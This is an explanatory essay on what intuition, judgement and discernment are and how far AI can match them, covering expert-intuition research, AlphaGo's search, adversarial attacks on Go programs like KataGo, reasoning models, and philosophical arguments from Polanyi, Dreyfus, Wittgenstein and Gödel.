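# Whether AI will replace human intuition and discernment, and what would make AI a threat to people

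## What intuition, judgement and discernment are

People use intuition, judgement and discernment to settle questions that no rule or calculation settles. Intuition is a judgement that a person reaches quickly, without being aware of the steps that led to it. Judgement is the wider term and means reaching a conclusion, quickly or slowly, about a particular case that no rule settles. Discernment means seeing which features of a situation matter, especially morally, and telling a good course of action from one that only looks good.

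Artificial intelligence (AI) now does work that used to depend on these abilities, such as reading scans, scoring loan applications and advising people on their personal problems. People therefore ask whether AI will replace human intuition and discernment and what would make it a threat to people, though they often treat these two questions as one.

A doctor uses intuition when she glances at a feverish child and feels at once that something is badly wrong. The hospital's guideline neither requires admission nor rules it out, so she uses judgement to decide, after some thought, to admit the child. She uses discernment when she notices that she was inclined to send the family home mostly because the ward was full and her shift was ending, and sees that this should not affect her decision.

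### Instinct, calculation, guesswork and insight

Intuition is a fast response that comes from learning, which distinguishes it from instinct. A chess master can spot a strong move at a glance, but no one is born able to do so. Turning towards a sudden noise is an instinct, because people do it without having learned to. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, counts some fast reactions of this sort among the innate skills that humans share with other animals. Calculation is slower than intuition, and its steps can be inspected. A reader who sees 17 × 24 knows immediately that 123 cannot be the answer, but has to work through several deliberate steps to reach 408, and could write each of them down.

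A guess differs from an intuition in how it feels to the person making it. In a method introduced by the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott, people learn a hidden pattern, take a test on it, and report the basis for each answer. They choose "intuition" if they have some confidence in the answer but cannot say why, and "guess" if they might as well have tossed a coin. *Perceptual Temporal Structure Supports Rhythm Learning and Enhances Theta Oscillations* describes a small rhythm-learning experiment in which these feelings were misleading, as people did better than chance on the answers they attributed to guessing but not on those they attributed to intuition.

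Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, distinguish intuition from insight, which is the sudden discovery of a solution after a long search that was getting nowhere. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, illustrate the difference with two examples. The Getty Museum in Los Angeles spent a year testing a supposedly ancient Greek statue, and its experts pronounced it genuine. A former curator of the Metropolitan Museum in New York took one look and felt that something was wrong, but couldn't say what. This was an intuition, though it is still not settled whether it was correct. In August 1949, Wagner Dodge and his crew of firefighters were running out of options in front of a blaze in Mann Gulch, Montana, when he suddenly realized he could burn off a patch of grass and shelter in the ashes. He had never heard of anyone doing this, and it saved his life. This was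 an insight, because he combined things he already knew in a way that was new to him. *Intuition as Emergence* draws a less firm line, treating intuition and insight as one process that runs for longer in the case of insight.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in 1992 that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information contains the answer. A toddler who sees a dog and says "doggie" is doing the same thing. Gobet and Chassy explain Simon's theory with an example from chess. A player slowly works out that, with a certain arrangement of pawns around the king, an attack that gives up a bishop is worth considering. Later, the pattern alone brings the move to mind.

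The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a chess position contains many such patterns, which would suggest many moves, and that Simon never explained how the player chooses one. Dreyfus thought that experts take in the position as a whole. But he and Simon agreed that expert intuition is fast, works much like perception, and takes a lot of practice.

The psychologist Gary Klein studied intuition where lives were at stake. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. They found any sign that he had weighed two or more options against each other in fewer than 12% of these. In over 80%, he had recognised the situation as a familiar type, and the usual response had come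 to mind with it. If there was time, he imagined carrying out the response. He gave the order if it worked in his imagination, and otherwise adapted it or went on to the next idea. The researchers named this process recognition-primed decision making.

One of their cases shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, half conscious, on the supports of a road sign. The commander thought of the standard rescue harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it, and decided it was too dangerous. He rejected a second type of strap for the same reason. Then he remembered the belts firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind with a single buckle. All this took under a minute. But the belts are made to fit over bulky coats, so the woman slipped through hers, and a crew on a ladder below caught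 her. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope around her wrists would have been better.

Interviews like these depend on people's memories of their own thinking, which Klein and colleagues admit are indirect evidence. As a sensible precaution, they pressed each commander for an account of comparing options, and looked for another description of his thinking only when he could not give one.

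People can also fail to notice when recognition is missing. Kahneman retells Klein's story of a commander who was hosing down a kitchen fire when he heard himself shout at his men to get out, just before the floor collapsed. He realised only later that the fire had been oddly quiet and his ears oddly hot, because the centre of the fire was in the basement below. Kahneman also met the chief investment officer of a large financial firm, who had put tens of millions of dollars into Ford shares after visiting a motor show. The officer seems not to have considered whether the shares were cheap, the only question an economist would have asked. He had answered an easier question instead, whether he liked the cars. He was satisfied with his gut feeling, which probably felt much like the fire commander's.

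### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, who had built his career on the errors of intuition, and Klein, who had built his on its successes, spent several years trying to pin down their disagreement and found less of it than they expected. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, sets out two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must offer cues that a person could notice and that are reliably linked to what happens next. The person must also have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

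Both follow from Simon's account, since nobody can recognise a pattern that does not exist or that they never had the chance to learn. Cues can be reliable without being certain. Poker qualifies because good bets pay off over time, even though any single hand may lose. Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

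The test does not include how sure the person feels. On their account, confidence comes largely from how coherent a story is, and flimsy, repetitive evidence can make a very coherent story. A person cannot tell a skilled intuition from a bad one by how it feels. Kahneman had learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure each time that he knew how they would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, and he was struck that his conviction stayed just as strong after he knew this.

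A chess master's intuition passes the test easily. Players can see the whole position, every game ends in a result, and a master has practised for something like 10,000 hours. Gobet and Chassy cite an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Intuition that passes the test is worth having, but it can still be wrong. In queen against rook, an ending that textbooks treat as elementary, world-class players took on average four times as many moves to win as they needed.

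Nurses in intensive care for newborns pass too, at least for some of what they do. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some cues were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the reverse of the signs in adults. The researchers later turned the list into a course for new staff. The same nurse may have no special skill at a related task. Expertise is usually uneven in this way, and neither experts nor observers can easily see where it ends.

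Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, collected political and economic experts' long-range predictions and found after fifteen years that they were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts, because long-range political and economic events offer no reliable cues, and the feedback is late, sparse and easy to explain away. Forecasters can learn from predicting next month's election, because the result comes quickly. But political pundits sound equally confident making both kinds of prediction, so viewers cannot tell the two apart by a pundit's manner.

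### Judgement and discernment

Most working decisions fall somewhere between the nurse's and the pundit's, and here the two psychologists still differ. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein objected that a checklist consists of if–then statements, and someone has to judge whether the "if" holds. Kahneman answered that uncertain situations are exactly where people need checklists, to curb overconfidence. He may well be right, but Klein's point still holds. Klein's fire study gives the example of the rule that if firefighters are in danger, the commander should remove them. The rule is good, but useless to anyone who cannot tell when they are in danger. One commander pulled his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy, but to a novice all roofs can feel spongy. Someone would also have to judge when a further rule about sponginess applied, so at some point a person or a machine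 has to judge the case.

Discernment also involves working out what is worth doing. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, for the ability to see what a situation calls for and act on it. He argued that practical wisdom deals with particular cases and therefore requires experience, so a young person can excel at geometry but is unlikely to be wise. He also distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad, and which a swindler can have. Practical wisdom requires good goals as well, and Aristotle thought these come from character, which a person forms by acting well over many years.

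Religious traditions have turned the same attention on the motives of the person choosing. The best-known Christian version comes from Ignatius of Loyola, a Basque soldier who spent much of 1521 in bed with a shattered leg. He noticed that daydreams of chivalry pleased him while they lasted but left him flat afterwards, whereas thoughts of living like the saints left him content. He later used such observations to write rules for what he called the discernment of spirits. He advised people to examine the whole course of a desire, since a bad one may look holy at first, and never to reverse a settled decision while in low spirits. He also suggested asking what advice one would give a stranger in the same position. The exercise can be useful even without the theology, because people often mistake what they want for what is right.

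### Three meanings of "replace"

The claim that AI will replace human judgement can mean that machines will judge as well as people do, that they will take over people's roles, or that people's own judgement will weaken once they use machines for the work that kept it in practice. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

In 2006 the chess program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two. Machines have long judged chess positions better than people, yet people still compete for the title and study with the programs to improve. Telephone menus, by contrast, have replaced receptionists at many companies because they are cheap, though they are plainly worse at working out what a caller needs. The receptionists still have their skill. An experienced doctor, however, might start to consult a diagnostic program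 before forming her own view. Even if the program is less accurate than she is and she still makes every decision, after some years without practice she could become worse at spotting the early signs of disease.

Even a high test score is therefore evidence only of how well a machine judges. Who will hold the job depends on costs, law and what customers will accept, and whether people keep the skill depends on how they use the machine.

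### Learned models, language models and agents

Most of these machines are learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting numbers to fit examples or rewards. To build one that reads X-rays, developers start with a program containing millions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. They run an X-ray through it, compare the output with the correct diagnosis, and shift each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished program follows, and often nobody can work it out from the numbers.

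A language model learns from a huge body of writing to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It produces whole answers by adding one piece at a time. After this initial training, developers train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants built on language models.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. In most current agents, a language model runs in a loop. The surrounding software carries out the model's output as a command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command. An agent asked to book a cheap flight might search, compare prices, fill in the form and pay, but it can pay only if someone has given it access to a card.

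That access is a matter of authority, which is separate from ability. Delegation means giving a system the authority to decide or act, so that its output takes effect unless someone steps in. People sometimes delegate to things that have no ability, such as the coin a referee tosses because it is fair and quick. They also withhold authority from very able systems. For example, a grandmaster who consults a chess program during a game is cheating, however good the program's move is.

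Bank lending raises both questions. Kahneman and Klein think that algorithms should make decisions on personal loans, because the results are fairer, faster and cheaper than loan officers' judgements, but they insist that people keep supervising the algorithms. A bank could instead show a loan officer the same score and let her decide. The score would be just as accurate, but if it were wrong, she might notice before refusing the applicant, whereas an algorithm making the decision would already have issued the refusal.

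## How machines acquire something like intuition

Simon argued that expert intuition is recognition built up over many cases. If so, a model trained on enough cases might acquire something similar. The best-known test of this idea is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, developed by the Google-owned AI company DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

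Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and the other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through every possible game. Programmers also failed to write rules for reliably judging who is ahead. Professionals often explain a move by saying that its shape looks right.

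### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used neural networks, which are learned models that pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. One of them, the policy network, proposed moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players to predict the move the player had made (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). After training, it predicted the player's move 57% of the time in positions it hadn't seen before.

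They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and strengthened the choices that led to wins. The improved copy could play well without looking ahead. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that simulated 100,000 continuations before every move.

A second network, the value network, estimated who was winning. At first the researchers trained it on complete human games, and it memorised how those games had ended instead of learning to judge positions. Its error on new positions was about twice its error on those it had trained on. They solved this by having the program play itself and training the network on one position from each of 30 million games.

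AlphaGo chose its moves by running a large number of simulations rather than relying on either network alone. Each simulation started from the current position and followed promising moves until it reached the edge of what the search had already explored. The program then evaluated the position it had reached, giving equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of quickly playing the game out to the end with a much cruder method of picking moves. Finally, it updated the average result of every move along the path.

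At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move before the search began. N simulations have tried a move from this position, and n of them tried this one. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and was 5 in AlphaGo. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search tries them.

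Suppose that c is 1.5 and that the search has run 60 simulations from a position, all of them through one of two moves.

| | P | Q | n | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 50 | 1.5 × 0.60 × √60 / 51 ≈ 0.137 | 0.617 |
| Move B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.05 × √60 / 11 ≈ 0.053 | 0.653 |

The policy network rated A twelve times as likely as B, and A still has the larger bonus even after 50 tries. But B has produced better results, so the next simulation explores it. If both averages stayed the same, B would have been tried as often as A after about 185 simulations in total, and about 770 times after 1,000. In a real search the averages change because the program discovers the opponent's best replies. When its time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often, because a few unusual results can distort an average more easily than a count.

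### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, which was so unusual that some commentators took it for a mistake. Its policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo went on to win the game. Lee had thought of the program as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In *From games to biology and beyond*, the company's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), still treats the move as the sign that these methods were ready for scientific problems.

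The paper came out before the match, so it doesn't include figures for Move 37, but we can use the rule to infer what must have happened. Move 37 was an extreme version of move B. After the same number of tries, its bonus would have been 6,000 times smaller than A's. But the search tries even a move like this eventually, because N keeps growing while n stays at zero. From then on, the move's score depended almost entirely on Q. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that Q must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability.

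This was only partly a victory of machine intuition over human intuition, though people sometimes tell it that way. The network that had learned from people would have passed over the move, and AlphaGo found it by looking ahead. But the search could recognise a good outcome partly because the value network estimated how good the resulting positions were without searching further. Klein's fire commanders did something similar when they pictured an order being carried out before giving it, though they considered one option at a time and AlphaGo compared many.

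Imitating people was still useful. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger copy that had improved through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of moves. AlphaGo was much weaker on intuition alone. The policy network scored 1,517 by itself, while the full program on a single machine scored 2,890, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning 79% of games. Later networks depend less on search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo, the strongest public Go program, plays like one of Europe's top hundred players without search.

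### How far this is intuition

A policy network's estimate has much in common with a chess master's first glance. It takes a few thousandths of a second and comes from experience of particular positions. AlphaGo's developers gave the network a few basic facts, such as which stones were about to be captured, but no description of what a good move looks like. What the network learned is spread over millions of numbers, and nobody can turn these into a list of rules that a person could follow.

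The comparison fails in other respects. People are unaware of the steps behind their intuitions, but they feel the result, as the art expert felt that the Getty's statue was wrong. The network produces a number, and there is no reason to think that it feels anything. Go players also knew what it meant to surround something long before they first saw a Go board, and they can use that knowledge when a position is strange. AlphaGo had only board positions and results. Its lack of feeling probably matters little for choosing moves, but not having that background knowledge turned out to matter a good deal.

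### Language models and reasoning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said on receiving it that AI is better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. A language model predicts the next word much as the policy network predicted moves. It produces sentences that fit without being given the rules of grammar or tact.

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke et al., 2025) builds on Hinton's remark. It compares language models to the fast, associative thinking that Kahneman calls System 1, and argues that human reason must always govern the models because they are fluent but can't correct themselves. The paper stresses that the comparison is a metaphor. The metaphor suits the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 quite well. When asked to multiply two long numbers, they often gave a plausible answer at once, like a person guessing at 17 × 24.

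It suits current models less well, because since 2024 developers have trained them to reason before they answer. The developers give a model problems whose solutions a computer can check, let it make many written attempts, and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. Each step the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can split up a problem, try an approach, run into a contradiction and start again. On a hard 2024 mathematics exam for American school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems, while o1, the company's first model trained to reason this way, solved about 74%. Reasoning models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the claim that they cannot correct themselves at all is no longer plausible.

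A reasoning model still needs something like intuition to suggest each step and pick out the approaches worth trying. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who says he usually feels at once what to play and spends the rest of his time checking it. A reasoning model works in roughly the same way, but the subject determines what it can check its suggestions against. A Go program has fixed rules and a final score, and a mathematical proof is either valid or not. A model helping someone decide whether to leave a job can weigh the considerations at length, but it is mostly comparing its text with other text it has written.

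### Training models for direct judgement

Writing out reasoning takes time and money, and in 2026 some developers trained models to judge without it. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev and named the type "System One models", after Kahneman's term. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes another, whose weights anyone can download. The paper defends the model partly for its speed, but also argues that an expert may respond to a whole pattern whose features are hard to list. It cites studies in which people who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts.

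Bongard takes a description of a situation, one or more questions about it, and the possible answers to each. The description might be a web page where an AI agent is about to pay for something, and a question might be whether the next click can be undone. The model reads the description once and assigns each answer a probability. It can only choose among the answers supplied, and it doesn't give an explanation.

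Ding and colleagues trained the model in three stages, which took about 85 hours on a single graphics chip. They first trained it on examples of correct judgements. Next they trained it to treat differently worded versions of the same content alike, which raised its accuracy on unfamiliar rephrasings from 75.7% to 85.9%. Finally they tried possible actions in simulated environments, recorded the outcomes, and trained the model to predict them. Its accuracy on a fixed set of such problems rose from 50.6% to 64.8%.

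The finished model typically answers a short request in 36 milliseconds. On DecisionBench, a test of 23,900 decisions, it was right 78% of the time and ranked fourth out of 61 systems. This is good for such a fast model, and may be accurate enough for sorting a company's customer emails. But the model was wrong on more than a fifth of the test decisions and over a third of the simulated actions, which is a lot for an agent with access to someone's money.

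The last stage of training is the most interesting because the model learns from the consequences of actions, as people must to develop skilled intuition, but someone else still has to choose the questions. If a hospital asked such a model only which ward a child should go to, the model could not reply that the child might be the victim of abuse. A large part of discernment is noticing that a situation raises a question nobody has asked, and in Bongard's design, whoever writes the request has to do that.

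### What learned intuition depends on

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert, reliable cues and prompt feedback, apply to machines too, but a machine also needs someone to have recorded the cues. The nurses who spotted infections in newborns could see the babies, whereas a model trained on the babies' charts could use only what someone had entered there. If nobody had noted a slight change in a baby's colour, more training would not recover it. This problem does not arise in Go, because the board shows the entire situation.

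Training also requires a usable measure of success. Every game of Go has a winner, and a program can generate more results by playing millions of games against itself. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but never whether the people it turned away would have. Even complete records can be misleading. A model trained on records from the ward of the physician who spread typhoid with his own hands would have rated his predictions as excellent.

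Even with good cues and a perfect signal, a model can fail on cases unlike those in its training. Lee won the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo with an unexpected 78th move. AlphaGo had been ahead, but its networks had rated that move as unlikely and guided the search poorly afterwards. DeepMind's team said a few months later that they had fixed the weakness. At the time, it was reasonable to expect such gaps to close as the programs got stronger.

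### Go programs beaten by odd positions

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all, and a simple extra rule stopped it.

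The next version found a more serious weakness. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones, gradually surrounded the ring, and captured it. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any human player. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

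For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost its ring of stones. Its confidence was as poor a guide to accuracy as Kahneman's confidence in his assessments of officer candidates.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *ResTNet* that amateurs can copy the method too.

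In ordinary play, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a head start to beat KataGo. *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beat AI* (Guancha, 2026) reports that he started with two free stones when he won two games to one in July 2026, and that many in the Go world had doubted he could win even so. He avoided fights and built solid territory. Pelrine could win with a trick even after giving KataGo a huge head start, though the two results are not strictly comparable because Shin faced a later version of KataGo.

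KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that this strong program misses a ring a beginner can see because its network learned to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that breaks down on larger groups. That suggested the problem lay in the type of network, which processes the board by combining small neighbouring patches. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this by building a strong program on a different type of network, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the attack. They now suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face the positions it misjudges.

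Tseng and colleagues also tested defences based on extra training. Wu had set a small fraction of KataGo's practice games to start from ring positions, and the retrained program no longer lost to the original attacker. But after the researchers trained it further, the attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human. They also found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. This trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

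The researchers then trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at a very high search setting. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The training made attacks less reliable and increased the computing power they required, but it didn't teach the program what the attacks had in common.

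Wu, Wu and colleagues had some success with a network that mixes the two types. In 720 games that began from ring positions, the attacker beat an ordinary network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%. But they used an existing attacker, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that one trained against the mixed network would do better. The variations on the ring look much the same to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation.

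## Arguments that machine judgement is limited in principle

Better training might one day stop a Go program from misreading a ring of stones. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that machines also face limits that no training could remove. Five of their arguments come up repeatedly. All are persuasive when told quickly, so it helps to write out each argument's premises and look for the one that fails.

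### Skill that nobody can put into rules

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that people can ride a bicycle with no idea how they keep their balance. They can also pick out a friend's face at a glance, though any description they gave would fit millions of other people. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the resulting picture was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

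Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a swimming instructor can name some of the movements, but the pupil has to discover the knack of combining them, which the instructor can't put into words.

Hubert Dreyfus, who disputed Simon's theory of chess intuition, turned this kind of point against AI in the 1960s. Most researchers were then trying to write down human knowledge as symbols and rules. The argument runs:

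1. Nobody can fully state a human skill as rules.
2. A computer can do only what its rules lay down.
3. So a computer cannot have the skill.

This was a very good prediction about the programs of the time. Around 1970, a program at MIT could follow orders about a simulated set of toy blocks, but nobody managed to extend such programs to everyday life. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that this was because the worlds of business or theatre make sense only against a background of shared human concerns, which joining toy worlds together will never produce. They suggested that a child learns how liquids behave by playing with them for years, and may have no theory of liquids.

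The second premise is the weak one. A learned model does follow rules, but only rules of arithmetic. Its skill lies in the numbers it acquired in training, so nobody has to spell that skill out. The Dreyfus brothers themselves accepted that neural networks need no theory of their subject. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense of rules that shape a system's behaviour without being stated anywhere in it.

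*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) concludes that the valuable part of a learned skill is exactly the part that rules miss. Its example is Cook Ding, the butcher of an old Chinese story, whose knife work no list of if–then rules could capture, though a robot might learn something like it by trial and error. The claim is probably too strong, because machines can sometimes put into words what experts cannot.

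Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics. Each included a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and the model was asked to write out the steps the experts were following. Earlier researchers had written a similar guide by interviewing four expert tutors. Groups of about 90 novices then replied to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those with the interview guide scored 0.43 below, and those with the model's guide scored 0.09 above, almost the same as the experts.

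Compared with the interview guide, the clear improvement was in how caring the replies were. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, so it may have given higher scores to replies that followed its own advice, though other models' scores showed a similar pattern. The result supports Polanyi's claim that experts know more than they tell, but undermines the idea that machines therefore can't acquire that knowledge. However, a novice who reads "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" still has to work out how to say it.

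### What survives of Dreyfus's case

Any set of examples fits more than one pattern. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that when a network gives an unexpected answer, it may have learned a different pattern from the one its designer had in mind. This describes KataGo's trouble with rings fairly well. The Dreyfuses concluded that a machine would share our sense of which patterns are reasonable only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a humanlike body that could be injured.

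Language models weaken that conclusion, because they learn from people who have bodies. A model can warn a parent against carrying hot soup over a sleeping baby without ever having been burned. But it depends on what people have recorded, and those records mostly leave out how a spongy roof feels under a firefighter's boots. A machine would need sensors and practice to learn that, which is a serious practical limit but hardly one of principle.

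Dreyfus also drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that things have meaning for people because people care how their lives go. In *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), the data scientist Heman Shakeri grants that modern networks can pick out what is relevant without rules, but denies that anything is at stake for them. A model can assign a 60% probability to one reading of a situation and 40% to another, but in his view it cannot recognise that some situations call for a commitment instead of a probability.

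*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same philosophy to argue that language models state falsehoods because they have no lived world behind their words. But letting a model look things up reduces its errors, which would be odd if this were the whole explanation. Shakeri's version is more careful, since he accepts that the machines perform the tasks and asks what they are doing when they perform them.

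### Rules for applying rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant held that judgement involves both following rules and applying them to objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* explains. A doctor may know every rule in the textbook and still fail to see that one of them applies to a particular patient. Applying a further rule about when to use the others would also take judgement, as in Klein's example of the firefighters. Kant concluded that judgement is a "peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught."

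Ludwig Wittgenstein described another version of the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on without a mistake. After 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. His answers up to 1,000 fit both his rule and ours. If we give him a further rule to explain what "the same way" means, he can misread that too.

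Turned against machines, the argument is:

1. To apply a rule, something must settle whether the present case falls under it.
2. If a further rule settles this, the problem returns, so at some point something must apply a rule without consulting another.
3. A computer can only consult rules.
4. So a computer cannot apply a rule to a case by itself.

The third premise wrongly assumes that a computer has to interpret its program. A processor's circuits are built so that one electrical state leads to the next, and the regress stops there. In people, it stops with a trained brain. Wittgenstein thought that a person who runs out of justifications can only say, "This is simply what I do." If the regress ruled out judgement in machines, it would rule it out in people too.

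Wittgenstein held that following a rule correctly depends on a shared practice in which people correct one another. A calculator that was adding 2 and printed 1,004 after 1,000 would be wrong only by our standard, since it has none of its own. It is much harder to say whether a language model that accepts and offers corrections has joined the practice or only imitates it.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that recognising exceptions in war takes more than adding another rule. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to attack, but miss that he is bathing or enjoying the sun, which might make a human hesitate. They argue that if people's sensitivity to such exceptions could be codified, someone would probably have coded it into the machines already.

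But Wood and Rebera are writing about opaque systems, whose workings nobody can follow, and these systems are opaque largely because they learned things that nobody codified. A skill that resists codification can therefore still be learned. They are right that no designer can train a system on every factor that might matter, but nobody trains soldiers on every factor either, so the issue is how well systems and soldiers each cope with something new.

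### Gödel's theorem and mathematical intuition

Alan Turing, the mathematician who first gave a precise account of what computers can do, distinguished intuition from ingenuity in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He wrote that intuition consists in "making spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning." Ingenuity consists in arranging statements or diagrams to make the intuitive steps easy.

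Turing saw that a machine could in theory do without ingenuity inside a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. The machine could list every possible proof until it came to the right one, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience." He thought intuition could not be eliminated in the same way, because of a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Gödel's argument applies to any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel gave each statement and each proof in F a code number, so that F could express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, that is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

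Suppose F proved G. F can check any particular proof by arithmetic, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists. But G states that F has no proof of G, so F would have proved both G and its negation. If F is consistent, it therefore has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas built an argument about minds on this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961):

1. Everything that a given computer program can prove is a theorem of some formal system F.
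2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove its own statement G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the program cannot, whichever program it is.

The problem is the third premise. The mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. It is hard to see how anyone could know that a system complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do is consistent. In 1902, when Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of his life's work on the foundations of arithmetic, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that its axioms led to a contradiction.

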